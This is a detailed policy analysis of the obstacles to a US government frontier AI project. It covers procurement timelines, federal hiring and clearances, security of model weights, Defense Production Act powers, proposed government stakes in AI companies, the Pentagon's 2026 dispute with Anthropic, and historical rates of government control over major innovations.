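GAO's main complaint was that NNSA had not compared its alternatives carefully enough. NNSA had settled on buying a supercomputer before the comparison began, and the selection criteria appeared to favor that choice. The contractor managing the purchase also did the comparison, although agency policy called for someone independent. A government AI project would have to choose between buying a one-gigawatt cluster for about $40 billion and renting one for a single training run at a small fraction of that price. A few months spent comparing the two could save more than El Capitan cost, though an AI company may see that time as wasted.

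The Energy Department's next large machine, Discovery, is following a similar path. Oak Ridge asked for proposals in July 2024 and wanted delivery in 2027 or early 2028, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *DOE opens bids to construct ORNL's next-generation supercomputer* (2024). Vendors had until August 30 to reply, insideHPC's *RFP Opens for ORNL's Next-Gen HPC* (2024) reported. Under the bidding rules in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *OLCF-6 RFP* (2024), vendors could discuss the machine with the laboratory's contractor only through one procurement manager during a quiet period. This kept the competition fair but stopped the two sides' engineers from working out problems together.

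The department announced the winning bid in October 2025, nearly 14 months after proposals were due, and now expects delivery in 2028. heise online's *Supercomputers* puts the cost at around $500 million. Discovery will use AMD chips that were not yet on sale when the department announced the order, so the hardware should still be fairly new when it arrives. If Oak Ridge had chosen the best chips of mid-2024 and taken as long to install them, those chips would have been near the end of the four-year life that Berg and Ho assume.

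At the same time, the department announced a smaller AI cluster, Lux, through a partnership with AMD, Oracle and the manufacturer HPE. Oak Ridge described Discovery as a competitive purchase and Lux as a new approach. Lux uses chips AMD already sold, and the partners planned to have it running in early 2026, according to Converge Digest's *HPE to Build Discovery Supercomputer and Lux AI Cluster for ORNL*. The department and its partners are investing a total of $1 billion in the two machines.

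| System | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Statement of need | Classified use, as planned in 2021 | 6 years 4 months |
| Discovery | Request for proposals | Expected delivery | About 4 years |
| Lux | Public announcement | Planned deployment | A few months |
| Colossus, first stage | Start of construction | 100,000 chips installed | 4 months |

The last row is xAI's first Colossus cluster, in Memphis, Tennessee. At Berg and Ho's prices, its 100,000 H100s would have cost about $4.5 billion, more than seven times the price of El Capitan. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others told the company that construction would take 24 months, but it finished in 122 days and then doubled the cluster in another 92. The company's timeline puts the full 200,000 chips at 276 days after construction began, so about two months apparently passed between the two stages.

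The comparison favors xAI in several ways. xAI's time is counted from the start of construction, which leaves out the time it spent finding a site and ordering chips. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* notes that the cluster went into a former Electrolux factory, so xAI already had a large building. It also bought a chip that Nvidia was producing in volume. Lux is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that the government can move at roughly commercial speed when it buys existing products and lets companies install them. But Lux is far smaller than Colossus, and the few months in the table leave out whatever time the partners spent negotiating.

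The best-known fast contract is the "other transaction", an agreement that most federal purchasing rules do not cover. Officials and a company can negotiate terms such as payment and ownership of inventions much as two businesses would. The Defense Department can use one to pay for a prototype, and if it chose the company competitively and the prototype works, it can order production without another competition. The Energy Department has a similar power but less practice using it. Under these agreements, officials often get less information about a supplier's costs and weaker rights to audit its books, so the government could overpay by a large amount on an order for tens of billions of dollars of chips.

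Agencies can also order through contracts they already have. In 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and military offices can buy computing under them without inviting bids from every company. This would be the quickest way to start a small project, but a large one would soon reach the $9 billion limit.

Neither kind of contract provides a building. NNSA has the most experience with secret sites, but its construction record is poor. Cost overruns on its major projects rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and delays rose from 9 years to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). These are presumably totals across all the projects. GAO also found that eight of the 12 projects still in planning were on hold, had design changes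 or problems, or were still being assessed for what such problems would cost.

A data center should be easier to build than these buildings, many of which will handle uranium or plutonium. But the record suggests that an agency should not design a new kind of secure building for its first large cluster. It could instead have a commercial developer build a standard data center to stricter specifications. It could also estimate costs independently before signing a contract. GAO reviewed 20 Energy Department contracts and found that officials had done market research for all of them but had not always made an independent cost estimate, although department guidance called for one.

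### Hiring and clearing researchers

A project spending $100 billion a year could afford to pay five thousand people $1 million each, but federal law would not let it pay its own employees that much. Under the 2026 limits in *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025), most white-collar employees can earn no more than $197,200 in salary. Senior scientists can earn up to $228,000, and their total pay, including bonuses, cannot exceed $253,100, or $292,300 at agencies with an approved system for judging performance.

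OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, as reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That is more than five times the highest federal pay limit. The figure comes from projections that the company shared with investors, according to Quartz. Because it is an average for the whole staff, the most sought-after researchers presumably earn much more. Stock is riskier than a salary, but federal agencies have no shares to offer.

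The latest federal recruiting drive, Tech Force, pays early-career technologists $150,000 to $200,000. That is generous by government standards, but it starts some of them near the pay ceiling for ordinary staff, leaving little room for raises. The program aimed to hire 1,000 people but had hired only 10 by May 2026, according to Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). A housing department official blamed other demands on agencies' personnel offices rather than the program's managers. The count was also early, since the program had planned only a pilot group for the spring and its first regular class for September.

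Earlier hiring drives were also small. LawAI's *US Tech Force* reports that the Biden administration's AI hiring campaign recruited around 250 people in a year, and that the last class of the U.S. Digital Corps, a similar program, had 70. These programs mostly recruit people to modernize agencies' software. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* announces a military branch of Tech Force, and this branch is also for software engineers. Even if all these programs met their targets, few of the recruits would know how to train a frontier model.

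Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on supercomputers for both government and industry, thinks staffing is the biggest hurdle and that money alone will not overcome it. In September 2024, a Vanderbilt University group proposed that the government build its own AI systems, partly with "more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood calls this idea absurd in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He believes skilled people will keep leaving the government until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. He now works in the AI industry and claims no expertise in policy, but the pay figures support his argument.

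The government usually gets around the pay limits by hiring through contractors. Scientists at Livermore and Oak Ridge work for the organizations that run the laboratories, so federal salary tables do not apply to them. Federal law caps how much the government will reimburse for each contractor employee's pay at several hundred thousand dollars, though agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. Hiring through contractors narrows the pay gap with industry but probably does not close it.

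Classified work also requires security clearances. Investigators check a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel and criminal record, and a Top Secret clearance has often taken more than six months. Meanwhile, a one-gigawatt cluster of AI chips loses about $2.7 billion in value every 100 days, even if nobody has permission to use it.

Security clearances are unusually difficult to arrange for frontier AI researchers because so many of them come from abroad. A senior researcher at a leading company told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at such companies were foreign-born and that many were Chinese citizens. This is one person's estimate, and some foreign-born researchers are American citizens who can apply for clearances in the usual way. Noncitizens generally can't, but an agency can give them a Limited Access Authorization, which covers specific information and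 normally nothing above the Secret level.

Harris and Harris want the government to expand these authorizations and create a separate clearance process for the project. Experts told them that the existing process is slow and misses useful information, some of it public. For example, it may miss a criminal record in one county after a person moves to another part of the country. Harris and Harris also think an executive order should let AI companies hire and dismiss people based on the new checks.

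Their main worry is that the Chinese government pressures researchers through relatives who still live in China. This risk is real, but suspicion can also do harm. In 1950 the government withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. Five years later Qian left for China, where he led the country's missile program. In contrast, British officials cleared Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos. Stricter checks might have kept Fuchs out, but if they had also excluded the other refugees from Europe, the laboratory would have lost some of its best scientists.

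Location is another obstacle. Most leading AI researchers live around San Francisco, and today they can use a cluster in Texas or Tennessee remotely. If the project disconnected its cluster from outside networks, they would have to move near the site or work in secure offices connected to it by dedicated lines. In 1943 the Army could ask physicists to move to a mesa in New Mexico because the country was at war and most of them had no better-paid alternative. A project today should probably put secure offices where researchers already live, even though that means guarding more buildings.

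### What security costs in speed

The case for strict security is that a model can take billions of dollars to develop, but a thief can copy its weights in hours. The weights are the numbers that encode what the model has learned, so whoever steals them gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. Ideas are even easier to steal. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some individual insights could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

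A former OpenAI researcher also described two flaws that together would have let an employee copy the company's most valuable model without detection. The researcher said managers knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months. This is one person's account, and the company may have fixed the flaws since. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that stopping theft by a determined foreign government may be impossible without government help.

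Attackers could also try to destroy the equipment. Harris and Harris toured a large AI data center with former special forces soldiers, who judged that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion site for at least six months. Simple additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack, but protecting the supply of parts would take much longer. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 percent of the small controller chips that monitor servers, and these chips keep running even when the main server is off. Harris and Harris expect moving production of such parts to the United States or its allies to take years.

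The highest security level that Harris and Harris discuss calls for a completely isolated network, hardware that cannot communicate with the outside, and rigorous inspection of devices. A former Israeli cyber operative told them that reaching it would be "really hard". Researchers on an isolated network cannot download the open-source software that much of the field relies on, so someone has to inspect each program and carry it in. Researchers might also have to hand over personal phones and laptops for checks and accept surveillance of their communications. Harris and Harris acknowledge that such measures slow research and frustrate the people doing it.

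Intelligence agencies have already run into a milder version of the problem, in their trouble getting the newest versions of ChatGPT onto classified networks.

Secrecy inside a project can be dangerous too. General Groves divided the Manhattan Project into compartments so that most workers knew only what their own jobs required. When scientists from Los Alamos visited Oak Ridge, they found that workers did not know how much enriched uranium they could safely store in one place, and had to explain how a chain reaction might start by accident. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer won permission for scientists to discuss the whole project at regular meetings. An AI project could use the same compromise, with strict security around the site and open discussion among the staff inside, although a single spy there would learn more.

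To reduce the delays, Harris and Harris propose that companies, with government support, develop tools that make secure work more convenient. They also suggest testing protections on a single chip or a group of eight before applying them to a whole data center. This seems better than writing a complete security standard first, because engineers could learn early which measures are useless and which ones researchers cannot work with.

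Secret organizations can also pass on urgent news quickly if they have a channel designed for it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying CRITIC, a system that intelligence agencies have used since the late 1950s to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. An AI project could use a similar channel if a model in training showed a dangerous ability.

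### Keeping a project going for five years

A five-year project that began in January 2027 would come under a new president in its third year, because President Trump cannot be elected again. Congressional elections would also take place in 2028 and 2030. The new leaders might cancel, repurpose or neglect the project, and Congress could also cut its funding in each year's appropriations.

An executive order is the weakest legal basis for a government AI project because a later president can revoke it. President Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A project that Congress creates by law is harder to end, but the law does not guarantee that the project will have enough staff.

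A government AI project could lose most of its staff after a change of administration, even with a law behind it. This happened to the Energy Department's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which Congress created in 2021 to manage large energy projects, including regional centers for producing hydrogen. The office lost most of its staff and contract support in 2025, after the change of administration. GAO found that the department had no plan for meeting its legal duties to manage and oversee the projects with the remaining staff. Harris and Harris consider the same department the most likely owner of an AI project.

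Work on El Capitan, by contrast, began in Trump's first term, continued under Biden and outlasted two elections. It cost little relative to the defense budget, both parties supported nuclear weapons research, and most of the work was done by a contractor's employees, whose jobs did not depend on who was president. An AI project run by a contractor would have the same protection for its staff, but it would not be assured of a relatively low cost or support from both parties.

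Besides providing long-lasting funding, Congress could give the project a director with a fixed term, as it does for the FBI. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model. That would make it harder for a new administration to change course on a whim, though it would also slow the project.

But a project can be too hard to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to be able to pause or abandon the work if they find they cannot control the models, and warns that a careless national project could do more harm than leaving development to companies. If Congress protects the project from political interference, it should therefore leave someone with the authority to shut it down for safety reasons.

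### How earlier projects avoided these problems

The Manhattan Project faced most of the same obstacles and produced a bomb within three years of General Leslie Groves taking charge. The Army commanded the project, but companies and universities did most of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos.

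Operation Warp Speed had a similar division of labor. Officials from the health and defense departments chose which vaccines to support and cleared obstacles, while drug companies developed and made the vaccines. The national laboratories have worked this way for decades, which is why Lockwood objects to proposals to bring their work into the government. Lockwood expects federal employees would face more rules and have less freedom to choose.

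| Effort | Who did the daily work | Special authority | What an AI project could use today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Companies and universities | Wartime power to award contracts without competition; first claim on scarce materials | Priority orders under the Defense Production Act; exceptions to competition that officials must justify |
| Operation Warp Speed | Drug companies | Emergency approval of vaccines; protection of their makers from most lawsuits | Flexible contracts, but no similar protection from lawsuits |
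| National laboratories | Contractors' employees | Long-term contracts to run government-owned sites | The same contracts, if the Energy Department owned the project |

The Manhattan Project's greatest legal advantage was that it could sign contracts quickly. A law that Congress passed days after Pearl Harbor let the president free war agencies from the normal contracting rules, so Groves could pick a company and start work. Current law also lets an agency skip competition when a need is urgent or only one company can meet it, but officials must justify each exception, and contracts awarded for urgency normally cannot run for more than a year. The Army could also draft young engineers and assign them to Los Alamos, whereas a president today is unlikely to draft AI researchers.

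Warp Speed relied on laws that Congress had written for health emergencies before the pandemic. They let the Food and Drug Administration allow a vaccine into use before full approval. An AI project would not need that power, since no federal agency has to approve a model before its release. But a company that trained a dangerous model for the government might want the same protection from lawsuits that vaccine makers had. For unusually hazardous defense work, a 1958 law lets agencies promise to cover a contractor's losses, though people the model harmed could still sue.

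Because Warp Speed backed several vaccines at once, officials did not have to pick the best design. In the Washington Examiner article, Laye recommends that the government play a similar role in AI by setting goals and tests, paying for a few ambitious projects, and helping with computing and security. Laye is certain that within a year this could produce an AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, but gives no evidence for that timeline. The vaccine program had a more definite target, and companies could show in clinical trials whether they had met it.

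These successes only partly address the doubts of Harris and Harris's contacts that government could operate a frontier AI project, because in every case the government mostly left operations to others. The cases support the form of ownership that Harris and Harris recommend, in which officials set the goal, pay for the work and oversee it, but they offer little support for a laboratory staffed by federal employees on federal salaries.

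A contractor would still need relevant experience. DuPont had been running chemical plants for generations when it took on the Hanford plutonium plant. The organizations that manage the national laboratories know how to run supercomputers and guard secrets, but they have never trained a frontier model, so the government would need one of the leading AI companies to do that.

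## Obstacles between the government and the AI companies

Private companies have the chips, researchers and training methods that a government AI project would need. The government can pay companies to take part, order them to, become a part owner, or offer them something they want in return. Computing is the easiest to get in these ways, and researchers are the hardest.

### The Commission's plan for contracts

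The best-known official proposal relies on contracts. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report, recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence. Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and corresponding funding for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. The Secretary of Defense would give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority for defense orders.

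Multiyear authority would make long contracts easier to sign, but the Commission did not say how much the program should cost. Martina and Tong (2024) noted in their Reuters coverage that the report gave no specific investment strategies. The Commission's definition of artificial general intelligence is also a poor test of whether the program has reached its goal. The first half describes systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, but the second sets a much higher standard by requiring them to beat the sharpest human minds at every task.

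The chapter's findings also weaken the case for urgency. According to the chapter, the United States leads China in AI models and total computing, and the United States and like-minded countries together lead in advanced chips. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. His argument is a reason to protect a lead, but it does not show that a government program would do so better than the companies that built it.

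Two years later, Congress has created a committee but no computing program. Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill in July 2025 for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (U.S. Senate, 2025). By December, negotiators had put a similar committee of senior defense leaders into the annual defense policy bill (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025), which became law on December 18 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, its job is to forecast AI development, assess what adversaries are doing and plan for advanced systems. It could recommend a computing program but could not fund one.

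The Commission has since made narrower proposals. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposes tracking technology for exported chips, a rule letting customers in countries such as China rent but not buy the most advanced chips, and a federal body to finance domestic industry. One recommendation on technology competition is classified. The Commission made 30 more recommendations in November 2026, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) named AI, chips and data security as the main themes. Congress often does not act on the Commission's advice, according to the trade law firm ST&R.

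### What the Defense Production Act can reach

The Defense Production Act gives a DX rating its legal force. It requires companies to accept rated defense orders and fill them before ordinary commercial orders. Most rated orders carry a lower rating, called DO, and DX orders go ahead of those. Willfully refusing a rated order is a crime, but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

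A rating gets one buyer's order filled sooner but doesn't increase supply, so it loses its value if everyone has one. The Commission wanted to rate items across the AI industry. If OpenAI, Google and Meta all held DX orders for the same Nvidia chips, the rating would not give any of them priority over the others. The act also has little force abroad. The president could order Nvidia to give a federal project the next chips it receives, but could not order TSMC's factories in Taiwan to make more.

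The act covers services and facilities as well as goods, and renting out computing is a service. Officials could probably order Amazon or Microsoft to run a federal training job ahead of other customers' work. The government would have to pay for it, because a supplier may refuse a rated order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. The act protects the supplier from lawsuits by customers whose work it delays to comply.

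The law is much less clear about model weights. Government lawyers could argue that the act lets the president require anyone capable of filling an order to fill it. A company could reply that it sells access to its models and has never sold the weights, and that the current rules let suppliers reject orders for things they do not supply. It could object similarly to an order to retrain a model without its usual restrictions, since that would be a new product. Courts would have few precedents to follow, because presidents have used the act mainly for physical goods.

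The Defense Production Act excludes contracts of employment from its priority power, so a president cannot use it to assign researchers to a project or stop them from resigning. Officials can use the act to demand some information about training methods, and President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on it, but a report is very different from the working knowledge of the people who did the training.

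The original act of 1950 also let the president requisition equipment and materials, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to take over a company's data centers today would probably need a new law.

Even if the government had legal authority to take over an AI company, it would owe the owners compensation under the Fifth Amendment, normally the market value of what it took. The Supreme Court held in a 1984 case involving Monsanto that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Taking over a business temporarily can be expensive too. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and the Court ruled in 1949 that the owner could claim compensation for lost customers as well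 as rent for the plant. An AI company could make the same argument. Its customers would have a weaker claim. When the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output in 1918, a buyer who lost a favorable contract got nothing.

Buying a whole AI company would cost about as much as building a very large cluster. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. That is 2.7 percent of US GDP, near the top of the $100 billion to $1 trillion range. Buying OpenAI would give the government few chips, because the company rents most of its computing.

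| What a project needs | By contract | Under the Defense Production Act | By taking it under a new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Yes, at market price | Probably, at the supplier's usual price | Yes, with compensation |
| New chips | Yes, after waiting in line | Yes, ahead of other buyers, from US suppliers | Only chips already in the country |
| Model weights | If the company agrees | Unsettled | Probably, with compensation |
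| Training methods | If the company agrees | Some information | Documents, but not what people know |
| Researchers | If they accept the job | No | No |

### Government stakes in AI companies

President Trump has shown more interest in owning part of the AI companies than in taking them over. In June 2026 he confirmed that officials were discussing government stakes in leading developers, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that would pass some of the profits from AI to American households. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* says the idea came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who reportedly raised it in 2025.

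By July, Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute 5 percent of its shares, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The proposal is modeled on Alaska's state fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Five percent of OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, or about $125 for each American.

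Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent government stake in the AI companies, and Trump said the two of them were not far apart on the economics. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes Trump's position partly to pressure from his own supporters, many of whom distrust the companies and worry about jobs. If the government had to buy half of OpenAI, it would pay $426 billion, or 1.3 percent of GDP.

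Anthropic was "sitting it out" in June, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial conflict of interest when deciding whether to limit the release of the company's models. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

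WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in June that nobody had settled the size, terms or legal mechanism of the proposed government stake. A person familiar with the talks told Axios in July that they were very preliminary.

A stake of this kind would not give the government control of any computing. Five percent of the shares carries at most a small share of the votes, and donated shares might carry none. Control depends on the rights in the agreement more than on the size of the stake. The government owns about 10 percent of Intel, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. By contrast, a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets the president veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters.

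Shareholders also have no right to use a company's equipment. A government that controlled OpenAI's board could decide what the company did with its rented chips, but it would still depend on the chips' owners and have to pay them rent.

The government also does not need shares to influence what a company does. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake became public days after Washington had delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model.

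### Land, permits and power in exchange for security

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes "Special Compute Zones" in the last part of its series *Compute in America*. Companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each in these zones. The government would bargain with things the companies lack, offering federal land, faster permits and help with financing new power plants. In return, companies would commit to protecting their models against the most capable foreign hackers.

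IFP sees weak security as a market failure. A developer that spent enough to stop Chinese state hackers would fall behind rivals that did not, so no developer spends that much. If every company in the zones had to meet the same standard, complying would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. But companies could avoid the standard by building elsewhere, so the zones would have to appeal to all the leading developers.

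Cheap electricity would not be enough to attract AI companies. IFP estimates that power costs about $560 a year per H100, only 5 percent of a data center's yearly capital cost. Getting power early is worth far more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs the owner about $5.4 billion per gigawatt, so opening a 5-gigawatt cluster a year sooner would be worth about $27 billion.

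The government has enough to offer that it could ask for computing as well as security in return, though IFP does not propose this. For example, a tenth of a company's 5-gigawatt cluster would be half a gigawatt, worth about $20 billion at the cost estimated for Abilene. The company would still gain more than it gave up, and Congress would not have to appropriate the money.

IFP also wants to use the Defense Production Act to speed up permits and relieve equipment shortages. The act is well suited to relieving shortages. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold its output beyond 2030, and a rated order could move a data center's turbines forward by delaying another buyer's. The act may be less useful for permits, since it has no clear provision for waiving environmental review.

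The larger difficulty is that the government has already offered some of the benefits it could have bargained with. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and open federal land to them, without attaching comparable security conditions. Federal permits are also only one cause of construction delays. IFP reports that a new transmission line takes ten years on average, partly because of local opposition, and companies increasingly build their own power plants on site to avoid waiting for the grid.

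### Why rivals would resist pooling

If the five leading developers pooled their chips, some would gain much more than others. xAI would contribute roughly a tenth of the chips and get access to more than nine times as many as it had. The company with the most chips and the best methods would gain the least and give up the most, so the developer the government most needed would have the strongest reason to refuse to join.

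Trade secrets make the problem worse, because a company that shares a training method cannot take it back if the project ends. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied the accusation. In a joint project, engineers from the two companies would have to explain their methods to each other.

In 1987, 14 American chip manufacturers formed a research consortium called Sematech. The Defense Department paid roughly $100 million a year, about half the cost. Members were reluctant to share what they knew about making their own chips, so Sematech turned to improving the equipment they all bought from outside suppliers. AI companies might likewise agree to share power plants, security tools or safety research long before they would share training methods.

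Antitrust law is another obstacle, since five competitors that agree to train one model are no longer competing to make the best one. But a willing government could remove it fairly easily. Under the Defense Production Act, officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors, and companies that follow it have a defense against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic. A voluntary agreement does not bind a company that declines to sign.

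Investors and lenders have claims on the companies too. Shareholders could sue directors who gave up chips or secrets for less than their value. Lenders that accepted chips as collateral would object if the borrower handed the chips to someone else. Alphabet's shareholders own a search and advertising business as well as Google DeepMind, and may not want a federal project to disrupt that business.

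The same chips serve paying customers. Suppose the project took half of a 5,000-megawatt supply away from customers for 100 days. At $50 million of revenue per megawatt a year, the most that Dylan Patel says Anthropic has earned, the company would lose about $34 billion in revenue. Renting that capacity would cost only about $9 billion at Patel's prices. The loss estimate is high because it applies the highest reported revenue to all the chips, but a fair rent would probably still not come close to covering the loss. Some customers would also switch to a competitor and not return.

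### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Companies and officials may also disagree about how the military should use a model. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's models were already in use on classified networks, but the company would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

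In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic would not drop its two exceptions, and Hegseth gave it until February 27 to agree. The day before the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement saying the department had threatened to stop using the company's products, declare it a risk to the military supply chain, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the exceptions. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated its model as essential.

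Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Defense officials said they had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, but they objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its product could support. Both sides had a serious point, since elected governments are supposed to control the military, and the department was asking a company to give up contract terms that the department had previously accepted.

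When the deadline came, the government excluded Anthropic instead of compelling it. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to do so, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department almost immediately. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said its contract included protections against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

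Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticizing it. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. Amodei still held talks at the White House in April, Deutscher reports, and in June Trump named Anthropic among the companies in which the government might take a stake.

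Competition protected the Pentagon in this dispute because another company was ready to supply a similar service. A pooled project would have no substitute for a developer that refused to join. If Anthropic had refused at the end of 2025, the project would have had about a fifth less computing than the five developers combined, and it would have lacked Anthropic's researchers. Threatening to exclude a company would not work if the company wanted to stay out.

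### Whether the government will take charge

Aschenbrenner thinks the government will overcome these obstacles because it will have no choice. In Situational Awareness (2024), he predicted that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expects a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the AI labs. Congress would then appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

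He imagines a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies, on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. This need not involve nationalization. The laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He argues that no start-up can keep its models from a determined foreign government, and that no chief executive should command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world.

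Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable but does not assume that officials would act quickly or well. He notes that in the early years of atomic research, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of government money, and that an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was possible.

The reply that a takeover "is not inevitable" is based on the many military technologies that governments buy rather than take over. Makers of jet engines sell to airlines as well as air forces, and the government keeps only the last steps of building a bomber secret. Whether AI can be bought the same way depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a military capability. If the armed forces have to add secret data, plans and tools before a model is useful to them, they can protect those additions and buy the model from a company. Protecting the additions would not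 be enough if a model could carry out almost any task on command, because anyone with the weights could then use it as a weapon.

American policy in 2026 fits both descriptions. The intelligence agencies want commercial models on their own classified networks, as a customer would. But officials also delayed the public release of GPT-5.6, which suggests they considered the model itself dangerous.

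Aschenbrenner's side has a good answer to comparisons between AI and electricity or steel. Many producers could make electricity and steel, but only a few companies can afford a frontier cluster, and these clusters are visible to satellites. A government could therefore take control of the largest ones if it acted in time. But it might wait too long. If several companies and countries were already close to building their own alarming models when the first one appeared, seizing one laboratory would achieve little.

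History suggests that government control is possible but not the usual outcome. In a set of 27.5 major innovations from 1886 to 2023, the US government controlled 7.7, or 28 percent. Control means making at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The counts include fractions because some innovations had shared credit.

| Group of innovations | Share under US government control |
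|---|---|
| All | 28% |
| Made during war or cold war | 35% |
| Made in peacetime | 19% |
| Cost equivalent to more than $1 billion today | 38% |
| Less expensive | 24% |

Adjusting for AI's high cost and for tension with China gives an estimate of about 30 percent. But the sample is so small that, by the usual statistical margin, the true overall rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 47 percent, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on which stage of a technology counts as its invention. The airplane counts as private because the Wright brothers built the first one, although governments later bought and directed much of the industry. By the same standard, AI might already count as private.

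These rates also cover control at any date, while Aschenbrenner's forecast has a deadline. He expects Congress's attitude to change suddenly, so its refusal so far to fund even $46 billion of military AI computing does not refute him. But even if Congress acted within weeks of a shock in 2027, a very large data center would take two or three years from decision to use. To be training frontier models by the end of 2028, a government project would have to run mostly on clusters that companies already owned or were building. It would therefore need the companies' cooperation or a law allowing the government to take the clusters.
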